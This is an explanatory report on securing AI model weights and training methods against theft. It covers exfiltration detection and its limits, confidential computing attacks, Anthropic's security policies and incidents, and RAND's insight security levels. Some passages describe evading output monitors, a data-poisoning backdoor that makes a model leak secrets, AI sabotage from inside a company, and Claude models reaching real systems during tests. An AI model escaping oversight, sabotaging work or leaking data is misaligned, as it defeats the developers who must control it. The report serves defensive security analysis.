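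When Rinberg and colleagues tested this check on an open model with 30 billion parameters, less than 0.5% of the traffic remained usable for hiding data, so a theft would take at least 200 times as long. Stealing a one-terabyte model through about a terabyte of traffic a day would take more than 200 days instead of one. Compressing the model sixteenfold would cut that to about 13 days, so the check also needs a security team that can find an intruder within that time.

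Honest servers don't match perfectly either, because tiny rounding differences between chips can change a token. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) reports at least one mismatch in 41 to 87% of normal replies, depending on the model, so an alarm that went off at every mismatch would be useless. The paper's method adds up weak evidence over many replies and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 1% or less, as long as traffic stays similar to that used to set it up.

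The method caught every simulated intruder who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 replies. It did much worse against intruders who knew the seed and sent very little data at a time. On one of the four models, it caught none of them within 250 replies, even at the highest rate tested, about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, sending the 2,000-gigabyte file would take more than 500 trillion tokens of output, but sending a 256-bit encryption key would take fewer than 9,000, about the length of a long magazine article. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that checking replies can limit this channel "but cannot remove it".

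### Confidential computing

Egress limits do not stop someone who carries a disk out of the building or attaches equipment to a server, and Brown and colleagues did not include such people in their calculation. Other defences are meant to keep the weights unreadable even to people who run the machines.

A cloud company normally runs a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer among several customers and can read all of their memory. Confidential computing prevents the hypervisor from reading that memory. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how this works on AMD processors. A small separate processor on the chip creates an encryption key for each customer's part of the machine and never gives it to the hypervisor. The chip encrypts data before sending it to memory and detects tampering when it reads the data back.

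The owner of the weights can also ask for proof of what software the machine started with before sending them. In a step called attestation, the chip signs a report identifying that software, using a key that traces back to the chip's manufacture. The report can't show that the software is free of flaws. The cloud company can still learn something from the timing of operations, and the owner has to trust that AMD made the chip properly and kept its own keys safe.

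Large models do most of their work on graphics chips (GPUs). *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) reports that Nvidia's protection for GPUs encrypts data on its way to the chip and controls which programs may read the chip's memory, but leaves the weights in that memory unencrypted. The paper puts the added delay at about 10 to 20%. It also reports that the protection covers one rack of machines at most, and that a single unprotected machine in a larger group breaks it.

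Control of the building is a more serious problem. AMD's design treats the cloud company's software as hostile but trusts whoever hosts the hardware not to tamper with it while it is running. Asad and colleagues point out that the cloud company is usually also the host. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment could defeat the protection on recent Intel and AMD server chips, and could pass Nvidia's attestation check while running work with no protection. AMD confirmed the attack in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and said it planned no fix because it considers physical attacks out of scope.

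Chuang and colleagues advise that users "must ensure they trust their cloud". A developer can't follow that advice if the data centre's operator answers to a government that wants the weights. Some users now require proof that a chip sits in an approved data centre. That proof keeps out a stranger with a tampered machine, but it doesn't protect against tampering by the approved operator.

### Scrambled memory

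CloakLM, software that Jain and colleagues presented in June 2026, scatters a model's weights around the GPU's memory, and the legitimate program keeps a map of where they went. Weights normally lie in long, orderly blocks, so someone with a raw copy of the memory can work out which numbers belong where. CloakLM also fills the connection between the GPU and the rest of the computer with meaningless traffic, which slows down copying.

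In about eight hours, the researchers could reassemble 11 gigabytes of a model from a memory copy without CloakLM, but not even 64 megabytes with it. CloakLM also increased the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes out of the GPU from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

Models with 8 to 30 billion parameters showed no measured slowdown while answering requests. Each reshuffle took about 1.5 seconds per GPU, so very frequent reshuffling does reduce performance. Loading took 9.1 seconds longer for the smallest model and 35.5 seconds longer for the largest.

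The weights remain unencrypted, and eight hours is very little time for an intelligence service. Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM against earlier methods designed for memory laid out in order, and they acknowledge that determined attackers may get around it. They say it is meant to make theft harder, not to guarantee secrecy.

CloakLM also relies on a trustworthy operating system and hypervisor, because anyone who controls them can read the map. A foreign operator that runs the hypervisor could therefore bypass CloakLM. In principle, confidential computing could hide the map from the operator while CloakLM made the GPU's unencrypted memory harder to use. Jain and colleagues call the two complementary but didn't test them together, and an operator who broke the confidential computing by physical means might also get the map.

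### Hardware that holds the weights

Gekker and colleagues describe a more ambitious proposal, a "secure weight module" that keeps the weights and all the computing that uses them inside a sealed, tamper-resistant case. Requests go in and answers come out through a narrow interface, and the hardware has no command for reading out the weights. If the device detects tampering, it erases its secrets.

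Confidential computing depends on dozens of hardware and software components, and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. The module would have no operating system, hypervisor or drivers. Because it would do only one job, engineers might also be able to prove mathematically that its most important protections work. Such a proof is probably impractical for an ordinary processor.

Banks and other companies already keep encryption keys in sealed devices, but those contain fairly simple chips. A weight module would need the computing power of a full GPU, and Gekker and colleagues want its security measures to reduce performance by less than 10%. They expect development to take several years. Leading firms estimate that making the module resistant to tampering by a state could alone take 18 months to four years. The designers also have to decide who holds the keys and how to update the device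 without giving attackers a way in.

The module is the only one of these defences designed from the start to stay secure in the hands of a capable state. But even a perfect module wouldn't prevent distillation, because people could still train another model on its answers. An operator that has the device in its own building can also spend as long as it likes looking for a flaw.

Until such hardware exists, developers have to control who can get near the machines. RAND's design for secure inference data centres strictly limits physical access, and RAND says companies could build such a centre today with proven technology. But its limited connections and fixed software make it a poor fit for a popular chatbot, and RAND recommends it for national security work, emergency response and pilot projects.

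## What Anthropic and other developers have done to protect weights

Sealed weight modules and SL5 data centres don't exist yet, so developers guard their weights with ordinary measures such as approved laptops, restricted accounts, network limits and monitoring. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most about its measures, including which attackers it doesn't expect to stop. It has added defences since 2023, but it now promises less in its written policy than it originally did.

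### The ASL-3 standard

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, in September 2023. Under the policy, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards if a model gained certain dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help people create biological weapons. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-3 has one standard for preventing misuse by customers and another for preventing theft of the weights. The ASL numbers don't correspond to RAND's SL1 to SL5.

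In October 2024, before any of its models needed ASL-3, Anthropic described the security it was planning. The list is still on its web page of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). Staff clearance levels would govern access to both weights and training techniques. Researchers would get tools that let them work without direct access to the weights. Anyone who needed the weights could get temporary access only by giving a reason, getting a colleague's approval and confirming the request with a physical security device. Anthropic also planned to plant fake weights as bait for intruders, sweep its offices for listening devices, and hire outside teams to simulate attacks by insiders and through software suppliers. It said that many of these measures were already in place, but called the descriptions non-binding.

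Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it explained that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, hadn't required them. Anthropic acted early because it thought its next models were increasingly likely to need them.

In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the security standard in what it called a minor revision. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly meaning very capable employees under a foreign government's control. Version 2.2 of the policy, effective from 14 May, excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders.

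Anthropic explains its reasons in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The weapons risk behind ASL-3 involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which Anthropic thought was more likely to result from a widely shared way around a model's safeguards than from theft. Only a few employees would be capable of stealing the weights, so they added little to that risk. ASL-3 also applied to models that could automate some AI research, but there Anthropic was mainly worried that an AI system might sabotage the company's work from the inside, which doesn't require anyone to steal the model.

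This reasoning makes sense for the dangers Anthropic was assessing, but it doesn't cover a foreign state that wants the model for its own use, because such a state may need only one employee.

### What an intruder would have to get past

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists ten controls on access to the weights. The easiest way to understand how they work together is to follow a hacker who has stolen an employee's password.

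The hacker also needs the employee's hardware security key, a small device that works only with the genuine login page, so a fake page can't capture a usable response. The login has to come from a computer that Anthropic manages and has approved. The hacker could try to infect the employee's computer, but it runs only approved software.

Some hackers bypass the login by stealing a token, the digital proof that somebody has already logged in. Anthropic's systems reject operations on sensitive resources if the request comes from outside approved network locations, so a stolen token should be useless on the hacker's own machines. Users of privileged cloud accounts also have to log in again every hour.

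Access to the weights then requires a second employee's approval. Anthropic separates the more sensitive parts of its network from the rest, so a break-in elsewhere in the company shouldn't lead straight to the weights. Its cloud systems also block attempts to write weights to storage outside the company's control. If the hacker gets through these controls, egress limits slow the copying while Anthropic centrally monitors for unusual activity.

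The list covers what Anthropic has installed but includes no test results. The same text appears in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, published two weeks earlier. In both that report and the February Risk Report, Anthropic says it looked for weaknesses in six areas: employees' devices, suppliers, physical access, cloud systems, the misuse of limited accounts to gain wider powers, and the removal of data.

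Anthropic designed these protections to stop most attackers who don't work for a state, including criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. They are not meant to stop "sophisticated insiders" or states that can, for example, combine several new zero-days in one attack. Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders mainly by their access. They have persistent access to systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access, so they are the people best placed to take the weights. Anthropic says that defending against these insiders and the most capable states would take more investment than it has made so far.

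This makes the stated aim of ASL-3 narrower than that of RAND's SL3, which is also meant to stop a dishonest employee with a valid login. Anthropic has adopted some of the measures that RAND wants at that level, such as approval by a second person, but it doesn't claim it can stop such an employee. A dishonest researcher would still have to get a colleague to approve the request and then move terabytes of data past the egress limits without triggering an alarm.

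### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

The original policy left the levels above ASL-3 largely undefined. Anthropic expected that some of the later safeguards would be too difficult for one company, and it hoped governments would be helping by the time its models needed those safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with version 3.0. Announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) said government action had been slow and safety had yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level. It was also often unclear whether a model had crossed one of the policy's thresholds, which made it harder to persuade anyone else to act.

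Anthropic used security as its example of a commitment that a company might be unable to keep alone. It quoted RAND's judgment that SL5 is "currently not possible" and that reaching it will probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. So it separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

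The justification for this is a collective action problem. If a careful developer stopped to build better defences while its competitors carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this situation hasn't arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, sets out the two lists side by side. These are the parts that concern the weights:

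| What models can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve ASL-3 | Prevent opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new types | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses | Probably security at about SL4 |
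| Automate AI research, or dramatically speed it up | Finish research projects on stopping the best-resourced attackers, and log all critical development work so that AI can check it for threats | Probably security at about SL4, plus controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

In the second and third rows, Anthropic recommends SL4, which RAND designed to stop standard state operations, but doesn't promise to reach it itself. The cost of reaching SL4 when competitors don't is a better explanation for this than RAND's judgment that SL5 is impossible today, which doesn't show that SL4 is impossible too.

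The recommended security level also depends on who might steal the model, since developers would need to defend against the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible safety regime. Anthropic adds that parties to such a regime wouldn't have to treat each other as threats to their weights. By that logic, American developers have to plan for attacks by Chinese intelligence unless China joins such a regime and demonstrably complies with it, in which case they would need less security.

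Some firmer commitments remain in an appendix. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their protections, delaying if necessary. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often be unable to tell whether either promise applies, because that requires detailed knowledge of what other companies are doing in secret. If just one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to catch up but not necessarily a delay.

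### The security goals

Anthropic puts its detailed plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it can revise at any time. It calls the plans public goals rather than hard commitments, and says it will grade itself on them. In the May 2026 version, Anthropic (2026) set three goals directly related to weight theft.

Anthropic's most ambitious effort is a pair of "moonshot" research projects, meant to prepare for a time when the world's best-resourced attackers might target the company. One is about "provable inference", which apparently means running a model in a way that others can verify. The other is a mock-up of a secure research environment. The first phase was due on 15 May 2026, but ten days before then Anthropic postponed it to 30 September so that the same people could work on more immediate improvements.

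Those improvements make up the second goal, which Anthropic calls "leveling up across the board". It has a list of important security changes and aims to complete a "strong majority" of them by July 2027. Anthropic reasons that attackers look for the weakest point, so a company has to get many small things right.

For the third goal, Anthropic wants to have central records of all its critical AI development work by January 2027. AI would search these records for signs of theft, sabotage or suspicious behaviour by insiders, including Anthropic's own AI systems.

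Early discussions on the moonshot projects made Anthropic doubt that isolated networks would be practical within one to two years. This is a serious problem for reaching SL5 soon, because RAND's outline and the draft SL5 Standard both rely on such networks. Anthropic said it still planned to complete the first phase, which might give it a more confident view.

Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but the deadline for the broad security improvements is several months later. If that happens as early as Anthropic thinks it could, the company could have a model that needs SL4 security while it is still fixing more basic weaknesses.

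### The security drive of 2026

Anthropic had begun many of those improvements in early April, when its security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, gives three reasons. Its new Mythos models were capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Its staff were using so many autonomous AI agents that the usual ways of controlling and monitoring access were no longer suitable. The company was also adding new infrastructure too quickly for a security operation of fixed size to keep up.

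The company put security ahead of other work, including research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

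Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, though it gave no figures. The principle is the same as in Nevo's calculation about trusted employees. The reduction also leaves outside hackers with fewer accounts worth stealing.

Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, so staff have to permit each connection a job needs. This leaves less traffic in which a thief could hide a theft, except on the servers that handle customer requests. Anthropic also required its internal services to authenticate to each other, retired old systems, and extended its monitoring of individual machines.

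Part of the motive was the behaviour of AI models. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during outside security tests. Anthropic said the incidents did not involve its own security, because somebody had left internet access open in another organisation's test environment. But it now plans for the possibility that its own models will try to escape its systems and that attackers will use AI models to break in.

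### What Anthropic admitted in August

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to mid-July. According to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on ai.rud.is, ASL-3 still did not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers who have chains of new zero-days. Anthropic said that no frontier developer, including itself, currently met the standard of protecting against these attackers.

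Anthropic also expected the problem to get worse, for three reasons. New computing capacity keeps coming online at providers whose security varies, which gives attackers more targets. Models are improving faster than defences. And developers are checking customers more carefully and making distillation harder, which makes theft more attractive compared with other ways of getting a model's abilities. A developer that protects its outputs well may therefore need to spend more on protecting its weights.

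The August list contains the same ten controls as February's. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic attached caveats to six of them but blacked out the caveats and didn't say which six. In February, it had marked only one redaction in the list. Anthropic has reason to hide weaknesses from attackers, but the redactions also keep outsiders from knowing, for example, whether a second person has to approve every kind of access to the weights or only some.

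The report also revealed an unreleased system called Model 2. Anthropic told Axios that it regularly trains experimental versions it doesn't intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Keeping such a model internal stops customers from misusing or copying it, but its weights are still on the company's computers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) argued that losing Model 2 would be extremely bad and that ASL-3 was no longer good enough.

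Few outsiders can check the security claims. The July policy requires a full external review only when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits information a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees that oversees the company, can ask for a review sooner. It hadn't done so by August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic also commissions another organisation about once a year to check whether it followed its own procedures, but this review doesn't check whether its defences work.

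Security and openness have also come into conflict inside Anthropic. All staff with regular clearance used to be entitled to the full Risk Report. Since July, Anthropic has promised the full text to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version to the rest, because some facts that matter to the risk assessment are too sensitive to share so widely. This is a small example of compartmentalisation, with the usual drawback that fewer people can notice a mistake.

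### The contractor incident

In April 2026, an outsider tipped off Anthropic about unauthorised use of its models. The company found that a few contractors at firms that label training data had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model, and had used it outside their assigned work. The Next Web reports that the route was open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biological requests.

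Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The contractors took no weights, saw no customer data and didn't get into the company's core network. They could only send requests and read the answers, as a customer does, so the incident didn't test the controls around the weights.

Journalists had reported what was probably the same incident in April, although the accounts differ on how the users got in. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the users belonged to an online forum and used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. They found the model using details from a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to help train AI. A person familiar with the group said it had been using Mythos Preview regularly, though not for cybersecurity. The Next Web noted at the time that Anthropic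 had kept the model from general release because it could carry out cyberattacks.

The 90-minute response was fast, but it began only after a tip from outside, weeks after the route had opened. A foreign intelligence service would have tried harder than a group of enthusiasts to avoid attention. It could have used the model for its own operations or collected the model's answers to train another one, which is called distillation. thezvi considered distillation by far the most worrying possibility.

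Contractors may also be an easier target for spies than Anthropic itself. Outside vendors had vetted the around 50,000 people who had access to its models through platforms for collecting human feedback. Anthropic conceded in the August report that, before April, someone with dangerous intentions could probably have got a job at one of these vendors. The job wouldn't have given a spy access to the weights, but it could have provided a less restricted version of the model and a place to start looking for flaws.

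### How the other developers compare

Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one, and counts this among its policy's successes. Companies with similar frameworks can still differ greatly in how secure they are. When Anthropic published its August report, The Next Web observed that no rival had released anything comparable about its own safeguards. Outsiders can therefore say little about how well Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or Microsoft protect their weights in practice.

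Slightly more is known about OpenAI because of the security reviews that the *Financial Times* described on 4 December 2026. Press summaries disagree on the result. Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) put both OpenAI and Anthropic below SL3. Faisal wrote that they were "at or just below" it, citing two people familiar with the matter. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) also says "at or just below", so that is the safer version.

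The difference matters more for criminals and dishonest employees than for Chinese intelligence, which even a company fully at SL3 couldn't count on stopping.

The rating comes from anonymous sources, but it fits Anthropic's public statements. The company has adopted a number of SL3 measures, but it doesn't claim to stop the insiders who could most easily reach the weights or the most capable states. OpenAI's rating is harder to check because there is less public evidence. Both companies are now hiring from American intelligence agencies to help counter foreign spies, as Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*.

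### Whether competition works against security

Better security could place a heavy burden on the companies, as ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) pointed out in its coverage of the reviews. Some of that burden is financial, but much of it is lost time. Engineers who rebuild access controls aren't building products, and researchers who need approval for each use of the weights run fewer experiments. Anthropic writes that work on its safety goals can require sacrifices and conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

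Growth makes weights harder to protect. The model list in Anthropic's February Risk Report shows that the company sells its leading models both directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. This brings in customers, but generally also means running copies of the model on several companies' infrastructure. Keeping very few copies, in buildings the developer controls, would be more secure, but a developer that wants to keep up with demand will take capacity where it can find it, including from the less mature providers that Anthropic worried about in August.

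Developers can also have a commercial motive for security, since a competitor with stolen weights could undercut them. The April drive shows that a company in this race can pause most work on new features when it thinks the danger is great enough.

A developer might not lose any customers, though, if a foreign intelligence service quietly used a stolen model, and the same is true of the hidden back doors that worry Nevo. Anthropic's choices in 2026 are consistent with a weaker commercial incentive to guard against such theft, but they also have an innocent explanation. Anthropic put its engineers on general improvements, which help against every kind of attacker, and postponed research aimed at the strongest states. It said the general work would do more for safety in the near term, which was a reasonable priority for a company that may not yet have reached SL3. As a result, protection against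 a top-priority Chinese operation will come later than Anthropic had planned.

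## RAND's security levels for training know-how

Egress limits help protect a model's weights because weights take a long time to copy, but the limits can't stop a researcher from describing a training method in conversation. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published a separate RAND scale for secrets such as training methods, with five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5). It uses the same five attacker classes as the scale for weights, so ISL1 should stop amateurs and ISL5 should stop most top-priority operations by the strongest states.

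A developer can choose a different level on each scale. If it thinks spies mainly want its weights, it might aim for SL4 on weights and ISL2 on insights.

### Why know-how is hard to guard

At SL2, a developer keeps its weights on servers and off laptops, which blocks many kinds of attack. It can't confine training insights the same way, because researchers write code on their own machines, discuss results in chat channels, show slides to management, and remember what they learned when they change jobs. The security team has to protect all these places and try to reduce their number.

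Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name four properties that affect how exposed an insight is: its size, how many people need access to it, the forms it exists in, and whether outsiders can observe it. Two more affect its value to a thief: how easily it transfers to other models and hardware, and how long it stays useful.

They illustrate their levels with a training recipe at an invented company. The recipe is a combination of techniques and settings that reaches a given level of ability with much less compute than competitors use, which saves hundreds of millions of dollars. The six properties might apply to it like this:

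| Property | The training recipe |
|---|---|
| Size | Small enough to paste into a chat message |
| Access | The training team, and sometimes other teams whose work depends on it |
| Medium | Code, internal documents and the memories of its developers |
| Observability | Low, because customers see only the finished model's answers |
| Transferability | High for general techniques, lower for settings tuned to the company's own data and chips |
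| Shelf life | Until competitors find an equally good recipe or a better one replaces it |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend, so a developer can't just protect a few obviously valuable ones. They also decided against matching defences to particular kinds of insight, because the same training recipe could leak through a stolen file, a stolen document or a conversation.

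### What worried the experts

The scale draws on a two-day workshop that RAND held in San Francisco in May 2025. Twenty specialists contributed, ten in person and ten remotely in their own time. They answered yes-or-no questions about whether each class of attacker could carry out each attack and whether defences could reduce the risk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues combined the answers into five-point scores, compared the attackers' scores with those for the defences, and adjusted levels that looked too weak or too strong. They also interviewed eight experts and asked for comments on the draft.

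Because the experts gave yes-or-no answers, a high score probably shows that many of them thought an attack feasible. It doesn't give the probability of success, which RAND's scores for weights were meant to give. Readers can't check the scores, because the appendix cited for them is about compartmentalisation.

The panel included four security leaders, four security engineers and three specialists in human intelligence (spying through people), but only one AI researcher and one AI safety expert. It was therefore better placed to judge what spies can do than how the defences would affect a research team.

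RAND ended up with 44 attack vectors, of which 38 came from its list for weights. Five of the six new ones involve talking, watching or listening:

- A former employee passes on what they remember, perhaps without realising that it is secret.
- A spy steers a friendly conversation so that a researcher gives something away, which is known as elicitation.
- Someone watches or listens from outside the building.
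- Someone hides a microphone or camera inside it.
- Someone reads a screen over a researcher's shoulder.

In the sixth, which is more exotic, an attacker plants material in a model's training data so that a certain phrase or date later triggers the model to copy secrets to a less secure place.

Watching a screen may be enough to steal a training trick, but it is at most one step in the long operation needed to steal terabytes of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries in which hired testers obtained sensitive information by sight alone in 91% of attempts. About half the attempts took less than 15 minutes. States have also worked to overhear conversations. In 2004, Australian agents posed as aid workers renovating government offices in East Timor and bugged the cabinet room during negotiations over oil.

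The experts were most concerned about human intelligence. Researchers are used to discussing their work openly, and conferences give strangers a natural reason to ask technical questions. The experts also thought even an amateur could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems or tampered open-source software.

An AI assistant that can read a company's whole codebase may also show employees code they have no permission to open. In 2025, researchers found a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat that let attackers extract code and passwords from private projects. The problem grows as developers give more work to autonomous agents. Anthropic said in August that its usual access controls were already no longer adequate for such agents.

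### What each level adds

The main defence is compartmentalisation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate it with an invented researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data for the company with the secret recipe. She needs to know how the recipe's savings depend on the data. Without controls, a colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop.

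| Level | Main additions | How Dr. Chen gets her answer |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Monitoring of staff computers, test models kept off the public internet, confidentiality agreements that cover insights | She opens the training team's files and reads the whole recipe |
| ISL2 | Need-to-know sharing, encrypted and centrally managed devices, formal exit procedures for leavers | Her manager asks the training team's lead, who sends a summary |
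| ISL3 | Formal compartments with codewords, background screening, software that flags unusual behaviour, no personal devices or USB drives | An authorised researcher writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and the system logs the transfer and raises an alert |
| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, isolated networks, shielded and soundproofed rooms, limits on travel and publishing | Two people approve the request, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would trace a leak to her |
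| ISL5 | Separate facilities, staff and suppliers for the top compartments, security clearances, no remote work | She never learns who wrote the summary, which a security officer checks before it crosses on a removable drive |

A hacker who takes over Dr. Chen's account gets the entire recipe at ISL1. At ISL2 and ISL3, the hacker gets only her team's work and a summary. At ISL4, a hacker who fully controls her team's servers still learns nothing more about the recipe, because the training team uses different keys. At ISL5, no network connects the two teams, so a foreign intelligence service needs a separate operation against each compartment, and an employee it recruits can betray only one compartment.

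A training run still needs the model design, the data and the recipe together. From ISL3 up, software assembles the secret parts only when a job runs, then removes them or restricts access again. This leaves fewer complete copies, but it makes the assembly software an attractive target.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many developers may already meet most of the requirements of ISL1 and ISL2, which cost little. ISL3 is noticeably more restrictive, though roughly in line with the rules defence contractors already follow.

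### Working at ISL4 and ISL5

At ISL4, a researcher leaves their phone outside the secure area, works on a wired network and may have their bag searched on the way out. They can't use a coding assistant that sends data to another company. They can work remotely only from a few approved offices, and they need permission for foreign trips. The company reviews their papers and social media posts when these touch on sensitive work. The researcher must report relationships that might expose them to pressure. An insider-risk team compares records of building entries, travel and communications to spot anything unusual.

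Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also recommend "canary traps" at this level. The company gives people slightly different versions of a secret document, for example with altered training settings, so that it can trace a leaked copy to its source. However, honest researchers could presumably waste time using the altered settings.

At ISL5, researchers can discuss protected insights only inside approved areas, and they might have to live on or next to the site. People in the most sensitive compartments can't work in any others. Only people cleared under one country's system, such as cleared Americans, get access, and insights are not routinely shared with foreign staff. That would exclude many technical staff at American developers. The rules stay in force even if systems are down or important work has stopped.

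Secure buildings, clearances and separate supply chains can take years to put in place, and some may need government help, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that might need ISL4 or ISL5 to start planning now.

The experts agreed on the basic measures, on compartmentalisation and on the danger from insiders, but disagreed about physical protection. Some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were necessary or worth the money, while most from intelligence considered them essential against states. They also disagreed about measures that would badly hurt productivity. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive, but they differed on whether protecting the secrets was worth the expense.

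### How much a stolen method is worth

RAND takes no position on which insights companies should keep secret. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was less neutral at the Council on Foreign Relations' CEO Speaker Series in March 2025. He said, without giving examples, that there were "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" and that people trying to steal them "may be succeeding".

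The main argument for secrecy is that better methods can make up for a shortage of chips, China's main handicap. How much they can make up depends on how fast they improve. RAND's estimate of a threefold yearly gain covers 2012 to 2023 and focuses on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei put the yearly gain at about fourfold, and Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated it at sixfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which includes later training stages, estimated 16- to 60-fold for models from 2023 to 2025.

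The table shows how many months of progress in methods would make up for a developer having a tenth of its competitor's compute.

| Gain per year | Months of progress worth ten times the compute |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 |
| 4-fold | 20 |
| 6-fold | 15 |
| 16-fold | 10 |
| 60-fold | 7 |

The highest estimates of algorithmic progress are doubtful. A reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that they depend mainly on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models could easily match them with less compute. Fast progress also makes a stolen method more valuable on the day of the theft, but out of date sooner.

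These calculations assume that a method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* makes this assumption too, for lack of data to test it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence against it. They trained small transformers and compared them with LSTMs, an older design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

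Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to the amount of compute that a notable model typically used in 2023. At that level, two changes accounted for 88% of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale: the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. The other improvements they tested added less than tenfold in total. Their own models had at most 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation is a very long one.

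If they are right, a thief with little compute gains less from a stolen method than the yearly averages suggest. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example, with invented numbers, of a technique that improves efficiency by only 10% in a small run but fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. This is somewhat reassuring about small groups and poorer states, but much less so about China, whose leading developers already train large models.

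More chips also help a developer regardless of its methods. In defending export controls, Amodei argued that cheaper training lets everyone build a given model for less, but whoever has more chips can still build a better one. A Chinese company that stole all of an American competitor's methods would therefore narrow the gap but remain behind if it had far fewer chips.

The case for secrecy rests on small groups as well as China. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some methods for improving finished models are cheap and simple enough for a small team to apply to models anyone can download. If such a method made it easier to build a weapon, the method's owner might want to keep it secret even from groups with hardly any compute.

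### What secrecy costs

Keeping a training method secret helps little if competitors soon discover it themselves. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek published its own, R1, in January 2025. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reasoning models as an idea that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. A subtle training trick may leave no clues for outsiders, and they say that some innovations stay uniquely valuable for years. Outsiders hear mostly about secrets that got out, so the famous cases probably make rediscovery look faster than it usually is.

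Researchers published some of the most valuable methods, including both of the big advances that Gundlach and colleagues identified. Other developers, including Chinese ones, built on those advances. If the transformer's inventors at Google had kept it secret, they might have preserved a lead, but they would have lost the improvements that others made to it.

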